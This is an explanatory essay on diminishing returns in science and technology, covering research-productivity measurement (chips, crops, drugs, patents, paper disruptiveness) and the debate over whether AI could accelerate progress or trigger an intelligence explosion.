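# Diminishing returns in science and technology, and what they imply for progress driven by AI

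## What diminishing returns means, and the argument built on it

Diminishing returns means that each further unit of effort adds less than the one before. Economists first used the phrase about farmland, where the tenth labourer on a field adds less grain than the second. In science and technology, the effort is research, and it adds to some measure of progress, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the yield of an acre of wheat. This matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) because many people expect AI systems to do a growing share of research. If additional research already produces less and less progress, a large increase in research might not produce much more.

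The world has far more researchers than it had in 1970, yet airliners fly no faster and few new classes of antibiotic have reached patients since then. Works in Progress' *scientific slowdown is not inevitable* lists further signs: fewer blockbuster drugs win approval, breakthrough patents are well below their peak, and output per person is growing more slowly. Video game graphics and tall buildings are other common examples of slowing progress.

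### Effort, output and growth

*Research effort* is the quantity of resources that go into research. Economists usually measure it by dividing research and development (R&D) spending by the wage of a skilled researcher, which converts money into an equivalent number of researchers. A budget that doubles only because salaries doubled therefore counts as no change. *Research productivity* is the growth rate of a measured output divided by research effort. Computer chips are the standard example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades (Moore's law), but *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Because the growth rate held steady while effort rose, research productivity fell to about one eighteenth of its earlier level.

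Total progress can increase even as research productivity falls. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern illustrates this in *Scientific stagnation*. World population grew from about 1.6 billion in 1900 to about 6 billion in 2000, a factor of 3.75. The number of scientists surely grew more than that. But even if it had grown only as much as population, and each scientist in 2000 had been half as productive as one in 1900, total output would still have been almost 1.9 times as large. So a long list of recent inventions does not refute the claim that returns are falling.

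The definition also uses a percentage growth rate, so research productivity can fall even when the same effort produces the same absolute gain. Suppose that builders, with constant effort, raise the record for the tallest building by ten metres a year. That is growth of 2.5 per cent a year at 400 metres but 1.25 per cent at 800 metres, so research productivity halves. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on Bloom and colleagues' work, objects to their measure on roughly these grounds. It accepts that ideas are getting harder to find on the scale they adopted, but questions why that scale should be the benchmark.

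### Four things that go by one name

Diminishing returns most literally means that new ideas become harder to find. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues against the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting the fish back. The first fish live in the shallows and bite at anything, and the later ones take days to catch. Economists call this "fishing out". Research can also slow down when ideas are still plentiful, because each generation has more to learn before it can start. The economist Benjamin Jones, quoted at length in *Scientific stagnation*, estimated that great minds typically became active in research at age 23 at the start of the twentieth century and at 31 by its end, with no compensating gain in output beyond middle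 age.

People also say "diminishing returns" when the engineering keeps improving but users care less about the improvements. The physicist Baird (2013), in *When will the technological singularity occur?*, observed that the average computer user uses about 5 per cent of the processor, so a faster one brings sharper films and more realistic games but makes the user little more productive. Equitable Growth gives the more general reason that people are much richer than they were, so any one innovation adds less to their well-being. This kind of decline does not show up in transistor counts, and the gains could stop mattering to anyone even if research productivity stayed constant.

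In other cases the next step is known, but physics makes it harder than the last. Baird gives the example of an elevator cable, which limits the height of a single shaft because beyond some length it cannot carry its own weight. Thorstad notes that packing more transistors into the same area means pushing more energy through it, which eventually overheats the circuit. The *technical limit* is the best performance that known engineering could reach, however much money is spent. Technologies that approach such a limit often follow an *S-curve*, improving slowly, then fast, then slowly again.

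Finally, work may stop because the law forbids it or nobody will pay for it. Baird writes that a bridge from New York to Paris would be physically possible, but 3,600 miles of towers and spans would cost more than any country can afford. More often, companies stop at the *commercial optimum*, the performance at which a further improvement costs more than buyers will pay for it. This can be far below the technical limit. A field in this position may have little research effort left in it, in which case its lack of progress is almost no evidence of what more effort would have achieved.

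These differences matter for any forecast about AI, because a smarter researcher might make up for a shortage of ideas but have no effect on a ban.

### The idea production function

Economists put the first of these meanings (ideas are harder to find) into an equation for how fast technology improves, given the research effort and the level already reached. They call it an *idea production function*:

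dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, such as transistors per chip, or output per unit of labour and capital in a whole economy. The left side, dA/dt, is how much A rises per unit of time. L is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. Here the input is research effort and the output is the speed of progress. The exponent β (beta) is the difficulty parameter, which sets how strongly past progress slows further proportional progress. The equation omits a constant on the right side that would fix the units.

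Dividing both sides by A gives the form that the economist Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses, with the growth rate on the left:

growth rate of A = L^λ × A^(−β)

This version contains two kinds of diminishing returns. The first, set by λ, applies at a single moment. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress; if λ = 0.5, it makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The second, set by β, applies over time. If β = 0, a constant number of researchers can sustain the same percentage growth forever. If β is above 0, the same number of researchers achieves a smaller percentage gain each year, so steady growth requires increasing effort. Jones adds that when β is between 0 and 1, percentage gains get harder but absolute gains get easier, because past discoveries help the next researcher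 more than they hinder. When β is above 1, absolute gains get harder too.

Jones estimates that β is about 3 for the American economy, assuming λ = 1. Once A has doubled, a given team achieves 2^(−3) = 1/8 of its former growth rate, so keeping growth steady takes eight times as many researchers. His β for Moore's law is only about 0.2, so each doubling of chip density requires about 15 per cent more effort (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15), which compounds to the factor of 18 over 21 doublings. Chip density doubled every two years, while the productivity of an economy takes decades to double, so we can't use the two values of β to rank the cases by difficulty.

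The equation is a modelling choice. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an analysis of how far AI could speed up technology, uses the same function but also considers one in which the growth rate depends only on the logarithm of the number of researchers. Under that alternative, each doubling of the number of researchers adds the same amount to the growth rate, however advanced the technology already is.

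### From past slowdowns to a forecast about AI

The sceptical argument comes in many versions, most of them informal. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. In field after field, more research has bought smaller gains.
2. The cause is that the remaining advances are harder than the ones already made.
3. AI adds to research in the way that more researchers did.
4. The effort that AI supplies will not outgrow the rising difficulty.

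The conclusion is that AI will not make progress accelerate. In terms of the equation, premise 1 is that growth divided by L has fallen, and premise 2 is that this happened because β is above zero. Premise 3 is that AI can raise L but does not change λ or β. Premise 4 is that L^λ will rise no faster than A^β, in which case the growth rate cannot go up.

Some sceptics support the first premise from lived experience. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) argued that he had seen less technological progress than his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, most vaccines and all antibiotics, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent during her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen the growth of information technology, the contraceptive pill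 and a moon landing that led to little. His comparison concerns how much inventions changed people's lives and doesn't measure research effort. On its own, it shows at most that gains shrank, and can't show whether each unit of effort produced less.

Nordmann mainly criticized extrapolation. Between 2002 and 2006, the rate at which a person could send signals to a computer through a brain interface rose from 2 to 40 bits a minute, and enthusiasts projected that it would match speech by 2020. They overlooked how hard the user had to concentrate to send each bit. Nordmann similarly argued that without advances in pathology and physiology, doctors could not use the extra data from "lab on a chip" devices, which take many measurements from one drop of blood. This is an early description of a *bottleneck*, a step that other inputs cannot replace and whose speed therefore limits the whole process.

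Baird, who teaches at West Texas A&M University, cited Jonathan Huebner's figures, according to which the United States issued about 350 patents a year per million citizens around 1915 and about 250 by 1995. Baird added that the height of the world's tallest building had grown roughly in a straight line, not exponentially, and that the air speed record had stood for 37 years. None of these series measures research productivity as defined above, because none divides by research effort; the patent figures divide by the whole population. The AI researcher François Chollet, who reached a similar conclusion in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), rejected patent counts altogether, arguing that they measure how many people work in a field and not how fast it advances. Thorstad gives evidence that bears more directly on premise 1. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their real spending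 on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields per acre dropped by 15 per cent.

People usually illustrate premise 2 with a fruit tree whose low branches are already bare. Baird contrasts Newton's law of gravity, which most people with a high-school education can apply, with Einstein's field equations, which many physicists with doctorates cannot. Chollet tried to derive the effect by simulating a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random amount of required effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrived one after another, and each picked the best set of remaining discoveries they could make with 100 units of effort. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher collected 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet acknowledged that he had no data behind the random numbers. The result also depends on the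 pool being finite, and he conceded that with unlimited discoveries progress would be proportional to effort.

Thorstad gives the clearest defence of premise 3. He grants that AI might escape one cause of falling productivity, the work of mastering a large body of knowledge, because machines are good at that. But he argues that fishing out is "a feature of problems, not agents", so AI researchers would face it too. Baird made a much stronger claim, that computers cannot produce anything new and that human intelligence therefore limits all progress. Recent evidence counts against that claim. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite AI systems that worked on their own and found better solutions than human experts to a research problem in AI safety.

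Premise 4 has had the least direct support. Chollet modelled an AI that studies AI and rewrites itself after every discovery. Each discovery makes it faster but is smaller than the last by a constant factor, so the total speed-up approaches a ceiling. With speed capped and discoveries still shrinking, the rate of progress tends to zero unless computing power grows exponentially. *The Singularity is not coming* allows for a burst of exponential progress at the start if enough big discoveries are available. Thorstad argues that a small loss of research productivity becomes a large one when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement. He limits the claim to growth by many orders of magnitude and accepts that falling returns may not seriously threaten a shorter advance. He also treats bottlenecks and physical limits as separate reasons for doubt, so his overall case does not depend on fishing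 out alone.

The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* makes a related argument without addressing whether discoveries are getting harder to make. It points out that steam engines, electricity, computers and the internet never raised trend growth per person in the leading economy above 3 per cent a year, and concludes that expecting AI to do so requires strong evidence.

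People who take an acceleration seriously often accept the first half of the sceptical argument. Chan and colleagues, who think AI could compress years of its own progress into months, name diminishing returns first among four frictions that might prevent this. They accept that chips, agriculture and drug development have all needed much more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress. But they dispute premise 4, because they think a workforce of AI systems, which improves and multiplies with each advance it makes, could grow faster than the problems get harder.

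## How research productivity is measured, and whether ideas are really harder to find

Most of the figures cited for falling research productivity come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom and colleagues. Clancy observes in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* that Bloom and colleagues set out to test a prediction of certain growth models, but their paper became famous for the simpler finding that, in very different fields, each further improvement takes more R&D than the last. Critics accept most of the raw data, but they dispute the units in which Bloom and colleagues count progress and researchers, and they disagree about the cause.

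### The method

A growth model that the economist Paul Romer published in 1990 predicts that research productivity should not fall over time. The model is the case of the idea production function where β = 0 and λ = 1, so a constant number of researchers keeps percentage growth steady.

Bloom and his co-authors measure research effort by dividing spending by wages. They call the result the "effective number of researchers" because it should also correct for differences in ability. A company that has to hire less able people will pay them less, so its spending rises by less than its headcount. For the whole US economy, they use the national accounts' figure for investment in intellectual property, which is mostly R&D but also includes software, music, books and films.

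Output is harder to measure because ideas have no natural unit. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines an idea as something that raises technology by a constant percentage on average, so that a steady flow of ideas gives steady exponential growth. The paper's reasons are that much of the growth literature uses this definition, patent statistics for most of the twentieth century fit it, and exponential growth is what has raised living standards. The paper acknowledges that a more accurate title might have been "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?"

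They look at single products as well as the whole economy because economy-wide totals can mislead. Suppose that 100 researchers work on 10 products, and a generation later 1,000 researchers work on 100 products. Each product still has 10 researchers and still improves by, say, 3 per cent a year. Total research has grown tenfold and the growth rate is unchanged, yet no team has become less productive. Several economists used this argument in the late 1990s to defend versions of Romer's model, but it fails if research productivity also falls within individual products.

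### The chip calculation

Chips are the simplest case because the number of transistors on a chip grew at a roughly constant rate. It doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, which is a growth rate of ln(2)/2 ≈ 0.35, or 35 per cent a year with continuous compounding. Over the same period, the effective number of researchers rose by a factor of 18. Research productivity, which is the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, therefore fell by a factor of about 18. This is an average decline of ln(18)/43 ≈ 0.067, or about 7 per cent a year, so research productivity halved roughly every ten years.

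The whole fall comes from the count of researchers, so the result is only as reliable as that count. Bloom and colleagues put the increase at more than 75 times in their draft of January 2017 and at 18 times in the published paper, with the same 35 per cent growth in output. The published paper also contains a narrower estimate that leaves out R&D unrelated to semiconductors. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that this lowers the factor from 18 to 8. They think the correction is needed because only about 10 per cent of Intel's patents in the 2010s concerned semiconductors. A factor of 8 still means research productivity fell by almost 5 per cent a year.

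To show how fragile the figure is, Guzey and colleagues add three assumptions. Half of the remaining semiconductor research might have gone into other products, such as solar cells and sensors, which takes 8 down to 4. The most gifted engineers might have left for software, so that the average chip researcher has a quarter as many ideas, which takes 4 down to 1. Chip companies, now older and more bureaucratic, might make it twice as hard to get an idea into production, which takes 1 down to a half. On these assumptions, ideas for denser chips have become twice as easy to find.

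None of the three is based on a measurement, and Guzey and colleagues call it implausible that the required number of researchers stayed constant. In a reply that the essay prints in full, Bloom and his co-authors ask whether anyone really believes that the same number of researchers, at constant quality, worked on Moore's law in 1975 and in 2005. It seems fair to conclude that the fall was large, though its size is uncertain by a factor of several.

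The assumption about talent is doubtful, because dividing by wages corrects for ability only if pay tracks ability, and in research it often doesn't. Guzey and colleagues give the example of Steve Wozniak, later a co-founder of Apple, who earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, when the average man with a four-year degree earned $20,516. If a growing field draws in weaker researchers at similar pay, its measured productivity falls even if the problems are no harder. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), cited in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), attribute part of the economy-wide decline to this process and expect it to be temporary. This matters for premise 3 of the sceptical argument, since a thousand copies of one AI system would all have the same ability.

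### Results for other fields

The table gives the other results. The figures for crops and companies come from the January 2017 draft and the rest from the published version.

| Field | Output | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930s to 2000s | growth of total factor productivity | 41-fold |
| Chips, 1971 to 2014 | growth of transistors per chip | 18-fold, about 7% a year |
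| Corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | growth of yield | about 5% a year |
| New drugs, 1970 to 2015 | number approved | about fivefold |
| Cancer and heart disease | years of life saved | between 1.2-fold and 25-fold |
| Companies listed on the stock market | growth of sales and similar measures | about 12% a year on average |

*Total factor productivity* (TFP) is the part of economic output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. Growth in research effort since the 1930s accounts for a factor of about 20 in the 41-fold fall in US research productivity, and slower TFP growth accounts for a factor of only about two. At this rate, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep the economy growing at the same pace.

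Bloom and colleagues used the companies to check whether they had picked unusual fields for their case studies. They considered the company data weaker than the case studies, and the companies varied widely, but research productivity fell in more than 85 per cent of them. The range for diseases is wide partly because it is hard to tell how much research went into any one of them. The count of new drugs is also a crude measure, because it gives a minor variant the same weight as a cure and does not measure the cost per new drug.

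An annual rate of decline can mislead, because it depends on how quickly the field was moving. The draft suggests that research productivity in semiconductors may have dropped so steeply because research effort there grew so fast. If problems get harder as a field advances, a fast-moving field reaches the hard ones sooner. For chips, Jones's β implies that a 7 per cent annual fall in research productivity amounts to each doubling taking only about 15 per cent more effort than the last. A forecast about AI needs the figure per doubling, because AI might compress decades of ordinary progress into a few years, and the problems would then get harder correspondingly faster.

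### Percentages or absolute steps

The choice of percentages is what the economist Brad DeLong questioned in the commentary for Equitable Growth, though he didn't propose another scale.

Guzey and colleagues use an invented example to show how much the result depends on whether growth is measured in percentages or in bushels. Wheat yields 100 bushels an acre in 1970 and grows by 3 per cent a year. Growth slows steadily to 2 per cent by 2010, while the number of researchers stays the same. Research productivity measured in percentages falls by a third. But yields are much higher by 2010, so 2 per cent growth adds 5.4 bushels a year, compared with 3 at the start, and research productivity measured in bushels rises by 80 per cent.

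On real chips, a year of progress added 1,155,546 times as many transistors in 2014 as in 1971. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, so by this measure research productivity rose about 64,000-fold. The percentage measure, applied to the same data, gives an 18-fold fall.

Few people would defend measuring progress in chips by the absolute number of transistors added. The Intel 8008, an early microprocessor, had 3,500 transistors, and adding another 3,500 to a chip that already has billions is a smaller achievement. This doesn't prove that equal percentage increases are equal achievements, but it suggests that the choice of unit should depend on the question. Forecasts about AI mostly concern growth rates, whether of the economy or of AI capabilities, so the percentage measure is the relevant one for them. Someone who wants to know how many more people a given research budget could feed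 would prefer an absolute measure, such as bushels.

Outside chips, the choice of unit matters much less than this example suggests. Guzey and colleagues show that crop yields rose linearly, by about the same number of bushels an acre each year. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which sides with the critics on most other points, reports that research effort on those crops grew between sixfold and 24-fold from 1969 to 2009. So the number of bushels gained per researcher fell by about the same factor. As Bloom and his co-authors pointed out in their reply, the same reasoning applies to the US economy, where TFP has also risen linearly since 1950 while research effort multiplied. If even linear progress requires exponentially growing research, exponential progress is certainly getting harder.

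Life expectancy is the only case in which "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress in absolute steps rather than percentages. It counts years of life saved because life expectancy tends to rise by a steady number of years. Guzey and colleagues object that choosing the unit to fit the historical trend guarantees a flat output series, so any growth in research effort will look like falling productivity. They recalculated the figures for cancer between 1975 and 2006. Research productivity fell 1.9-fold when measured in percentages, but rose 1.2-fold on the assumption that each extra year of life takes more ideas than the one before. That assumption is plausible because the risk of death climbs steeply with age.

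The objection is right about the word "ideas", because a series built this way can't show whether individual discoveries were harder to make. But the series can show whether a field needed more researchers to keep up its past pace, and premise 1 of the sceptical argument is only about that.

Guzey and colleagues also object that the economy-wide result relies on TFP, which they say measures innovation badly. US TFP fell by about 2 per cent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16 per cent and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italian TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although income per person had doubled. Free services can also lower measured output, as Wikipedia did by replacing encyclopedias that people used to pay for. These examples make it hard to draw conclusions about discoveries from the 41-fold figure,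 but they don't affect the results for chips and crops, which don't use TFP.

### Counting patents

All of these measures infer ideas from their results. If corn yields stop rising, the cause might be a lack of better seeds, or farmers might not be buying the better seeds that exist. Fort and colleagues try to separate the two by measuring ideas directly, as patents. They linked US patents to Census Bureau records of all private-sector employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021. In these data, growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat while R&D tripled, the same pattern that started the debate. The researchers then test in several ways whether companies have become worse at turning R&D into patents.

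The simplest test divides the number of patents by R&D spending, adjusted for consumer prices. Earlier economists found that this ratio fell from the 1970s, and Fort and colleagues find the same among companies listed on the stock market. But the ratio rose across all companies in the R&D surveys, listed and unlisted. The results differ because patenting has moved away from the companies that economists usually study. Manufacturers' share of "breakthrough" patents fell from 73 to 12 per cent over the period, while the share held by companies in information, management and professional services rose to 66 per cent. Patents count as breakthroughs if they score in the top 5 per cent on a measure of how much their text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones.

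Companies also produced about three times as many breakthroughs per dollar as in 1977, according to Asterisk, which relies on a version of Fort and colleagues (2025) circulated a year earlier. The essay reports a 50 per cent rise in ordinary patents per dollar, but adds that the ratio varies so much that the researchers could not be confident it had risen at all, only that it had not fallen by much.

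Fort and colleagues' choice of deflator probably works against their conclusion. Bloom and colleagues divide spending by skilled wages, which have risen faster than consumer prices. If Fort and colleagues had done the same, they would have counted fewer researchers in recent years, and so found more patents per researcher.

Next they estimate the elasticity of a company's patents with respect to its R&D spending, which almost doubled from 0.26 in the late 1970s to 0.48 in the 2010s. A company that doubled its R&D would thus have gained about 20 per cent more patents in the earlier period and about 39 per cent more in the later one. Both elasticities are well below 1, so within a given company and year each further dollar still yields fewer patents than the one before, but the drop is smaller than it used to be. The authors note that these estimates are correlations. A company with a promising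 project may well raise its R&D and its patenting together.

The remaining test on this side is whether patenting has declined for all companies at once, after accounting for what each spends. Such a decline would suggest fishing out, since every company draws on the same pool of discoveries. Fort and colleagues ran 18 versions of the test and found a statistically significant decline in two.

### Whether patents measure ideas

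Dividing patent counts by R&D answers Chollet's objection that they only measure how many people work in a field. But companies keep many inventions secret, patents vary hugely in value, and the patent office may have become more lenient. Leniency is a particular problem for the test of a common downward drift, because it would raise patenting at all companies at once and could hide a decline in real ideas. Counting citations and breakthroughs is a partial safeguard, though those series stop in 2011. Fort and colleagues also acknowledge that patentable ideas may have become easier to find while unpatented ones, which might matter more for growth, have become scarcer.

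More patents per dollar would be consistent with falling research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it, even if patents measured ideas perfectly. As Jones noted, when β lies between 0 and 1, absolute gains get easier while percentage gains get harder. So if each patent adds a fixed amount to technology, researchers can produce more patents each year and still deliver a smaller percentage improvement. The two papers conflict only if each patent improves technology by a fixed percentage.

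A company with 100 patents needs 10 more to expand its stock by 10 per cent, while a company with 200 needs 20 more. If a company's stock has doubled and its R&D yields 50 per cent more patents per dollar, each dollar expands the stock by a smaller percentage than before. This matters because Fort and colleagues use the percentage growth of the stock when they later relate patents to economic growth.

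Their results still count against a strong version of the fishing-out story, in which researchers find fewer and fewer new things by any measure. They do much less than the paper's title suggests to settle the weaker claim that steady percentage growth takes more and more research.

### Disruptive papers

There is a similar dispute about scientific papers. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Park, Leahey and Funk examined 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents using the CD index, which is based on how later work cites a paper or patent. A later paper counts +1 if it cites the original paper but none of its references, since the original then seems to have replaced what came before. It counts −1 if it cites the original and any of its references, since the original then seems to have built on earlier work. It counts 0 if it cites only the references. The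 index is the average of these scores, so it runs from −1 to +1.

Average scores fell steeply in every broad field. In the physical sciences, the average fell from 0.36 in 1945 to about 0 in 2010. Yet the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant. Since the total number of papers grew enormously, one can argue for steady progress by looking at the count of highly disruptive papers, or for collapsing productivity by looking at their share.

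Critics argue in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that the measured decline is driven by papers for which the database lists no references. Nobody can cite such a paper together with its references, so any citation gives it the maximum score of +1. Many of these papers did have references that are missing from the database, and such gaps are more common for older work. Average disruptiveness would then fall simply because record-keeping improved. The critics report that most of the decline disappears when they remove these papers.

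Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains after removing papers without recorded references, including in the critics' own regression. They also said that the critics had used a database with far more missing references than their own. Both sides therefore agree that papers without recorded references distort the average, but they disagree about how much decline remains without them.

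Reference lists have also grown longer over the decades, so a later author is more likely to cite both a paper and one of the works it references, which lowers the paper's score on the index even if its content is just as original. The index also doesn't measure research effort, so it can't show how much progress an additional scientist would bring, though it might show that the character of science has changed. For patents, it gives the opposite result from the breakthrough measure that Fort and colleagues use, which compares texts and ignores citations. This disagreement is a good reason not to put much weight on either as a measure of quality.

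### From ideas to growth

If companies still find ideas as readily as before, something else must explain why three times as much R&D brings no faster growth. Each idea might now do less for the company that has it. To test this, Fort and colleagues compared the growth of each company's patent stock with the growth of its sales per worker over five years. The relationship was positive in most periods and did not weaken; if anything, it was strongest in the later years. However, the growth that remained after they accounted for patents declined. Companies' own patents predicted fairly consistent growth throughout, while conditions common to all companies lowered growth, especially after 2002.

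The paper doesn't identify those conditions. One possibility it raises is that companies now gain less from other companies' ideas. If that were the cause, the slowdown would still be related to ideas, because economists expect much of the benefit of research to reach people who didn't pay for it.

Asterisk blames markets instead. An economy's productivity depends on how good each company is and on how much of the market the good ones win, which economists call *allocative efficiency*. The essay cites Decker and colleagues (2017), who found that the typical US company's productivity kept growing at its old rate while less productive companies gained market share, and Akcigit and Ates (2020), who attribute almost all of the loss of dynamism in US business to lagging companies no longer catching up with the leaders. Another sign is that the stock market values the average new patent less than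 it used to. Asterisk admits that nobody knows why markets stopped rewarding better companies, but its suggestions include the market power of incumbents, regulation and weaker financing of promising firms.

A related finding suggests why research could pay off for individual companies without adding much to the economy as a whole. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a Census Bureau working paper on US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, reports that the returns to R&D rose sharply, the results of R&D became obsolete faster, and technological rivalry increased. A company that takes customers from a rival by making its product obsolete earns a high return, but the economy gains only the new product's improvement over the old one. This would be consistent with patents being strongly linked to growth at individual companies while overall growth stays flat. It also means that the company-level link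 is weak evidence about how much ideas contribute to the economy.

Since the late 1970s, R&D has roughly tripled with no rise in growth. If markets were the whole explanation, they would now have to turn research into growth about a third as well as they did then, which is a large decline but perhaps not an absurd one. But research productivity in the US economy has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, and it is hard to believe that markets became 41 times worse. The slowdown in growth that Asterisk tries to explain accounts for only a factor of about two of that fall.

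Chips are the clearest counterexample. Manufacturers adopted each advance as soon as they could make it work, and density kept doubling for decades, so poor adoption can't be the reason that each doubling needed at least eight times as many researchers by 2014 as in 1971. In this field, premise 2 of the sceptical argument looks right, and further progress did become harder. The cause is still unsettled for the economy as a whole. If Asterisk is right about it, AI systems could keep producing inventions at a high rate, but those inventions would face the same obstacles to reaching customers that human inventions face now.

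## Drugs: rising costs and the shortage of new antibiotics

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion dollars of company R&D spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years, a roughly hundredfold fall overall. The equity analyst Jack Scannell and three co-authors named this pattern *Eroom's law*, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelt backwards, in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012).

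Productivity here means the number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted dollar spent. Halving every nine years would make it fall 32-fold between 1970 and 2015. Bloom's drug series, which divides spending by wages instead, falls only about fivefold over that period. Part of the gap is because skilled wages have risen faster than consumer prices.

Munos (2009) examined the roughly 1,200 new drugs that the FDA had approved since 1950 and found that companies' annual output had been essentially constant, despite their attempts to raise it. By 2010, according to Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*, each new drug took an average of $2.17 billion in R&D, including the cost of failures. Companies needed far more money than before just to produce the same number of drugs each year, so the dispute about percentages and absolute steps matters little here.

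A count of approvals gives minor variants the same weight as cures and ignores changes in what an approval means. Scannell notes in *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, an essay for the OECD, that an approval granted today is not the same as one granted in the 1960s.

### Four proposed causes

Scannell and his co-authors called one cause the "better than the Beatles" problem. Songwriters would struggle to sell new songs if every Beatles record were free and listeners never got bored of them. Drug companies face a similar problem, because old drugs still work after their patents expire, and the drugs become much cheaper. Scannell reports that generic versions often settle at around 10 per cent of the original price, and that their share of US prescriptions grew from about a third in 1994 to over 90 per cent. A new drug for high blood pressure, for example,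 has to beat several good ones that cost almost nothing.

The "cautious regulator" problem is that authorities tighten their rules after each drug scandal and rarely loosen them. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects, a 1962 US law required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. The "throw money at it" tendency is to add staff and projects in the hope of beating competitors, which is easy while profits are high. The industry's net income was about twice its R&D spending in the early 1960s and is now lower than its R&D spending.

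The last cause is what the 2012 paper calls the "basic research–brute force" bias. Companies came to believe they could find drugs more reliably by identifying a molecule involved in a disease and testing huge numbers of compounds against it. They gave up older methods, which relied more on watching what a compound did in animals and patients.

None of these four causes requires that useful drugs are running out. The Beatles problem makes a discovery less valuable without making it harder to find, and stricter rules make each attempt more expensive. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) criticize the usual explanation that the low-hanging fruit has been picked. They say that people who give this explanation rarely define the fruit and tend to argue in a circle, inferring that the remaining drugs are hard to find because research has become less efficient. They also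 think these people underestimate how hard the early discoveries were.

However, cheap generics push research towards harder problems. If a disease already has good, cheap drugs, companies turn to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where decades of effort have produced little. The average project then gets harder, even if there are still untried ideas for treating high blood pressure. This is a weaker version of premise 2 of the sceptical argument, and it depends as much on which drugs are profitable as on the limits of biology.

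### What has happened since 2010

Drug approvals have risen since about 2010. The US Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* reports 60 per cent more new drugs in 2010–2019 than in the previous decade, with a peak of 59 in 2018. Spending on research and development also rose, reaching $83 billion in 2019, about ten times the annual level of the 1980s after adjusting for inflation.

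Sources disagree about how this affected Eroom's law. Scannell's OECD essay describes a break in the trend around 2010, followed by a modest uptick. *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an essay by a biotech investor in The Century of Biology, interprets more recent data from Scannell as showing that the decline has continued steadily. *Talking About Eroom's Law*, a blog post by tlint101 that rebuilds the series from public figures up to 2024, finds about 0.4 drugs per billion dollars in 2012–2015 and a small rise afterwards. The blog post is a weak source, but the increase in approvals also makes it unlikely that the old trend continued, since the ratio would then have fallen by about two thirds between 2010 and 2024. Most plausibly, the ratio has been roughly flat at a very low level.

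Part of the improvement comes from drugs for small groups of patients. Scannell notes that the number of eligible patients per new drug has declined, partly because companies work more on rare diseases. A measure based on the number of eligible patients would therefore show a smaller recovery.

Returns on R&D have improved too, though mostly because of one kind of drug. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* estimates that the largest companies' expected annual return on R&D fell from 10.1 per cent in 2010 to 1.2 per cent in 2022, then recovered to 7.0 per cent in 2025. Without GLP-1 therapies, the new obesity and diabetes drugs, the 2025 figure would be 2.9 per cent. Over the same 15 years, the average cost of bringing a late-stage drug to market rose from $1.19 billion to $2.67 billion.

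### Why a better test can beat a bigger search

Eroom's law is surprising because most of the tools got better. Scannell and Bosley cite estimates that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s, that DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster, and that the cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein fell tenfold. Their explanation is that companies used these tools to run much larger searches with less accurate tests.

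A test of drug candidates might be a chemical reaction in a dish, a sick mouse or the judgement of an experienced chemist. The test's *predictive validity* is how closely its ranking of the candidates matches the ranking one would get by trying them all in patients. Its value is a correlation, where 0 means the test is useless and 1 means it is perfect.

A slightly better test can help as much as testing ten times as many compounds. Suppose a company tests 1,000 compounds and picks the one with the highest score. If scores follow a normal distribution, the highest is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If the test has a correlation of 0.5 with benefit in patients, the chosen compound's expected benefit is half as far above the mean, at 1.62 standard deviations. Testing 10,000 compounds raises this to 1.93, while testing the original 1,000 with a correlation of 0.6 raises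 it to 1.94.

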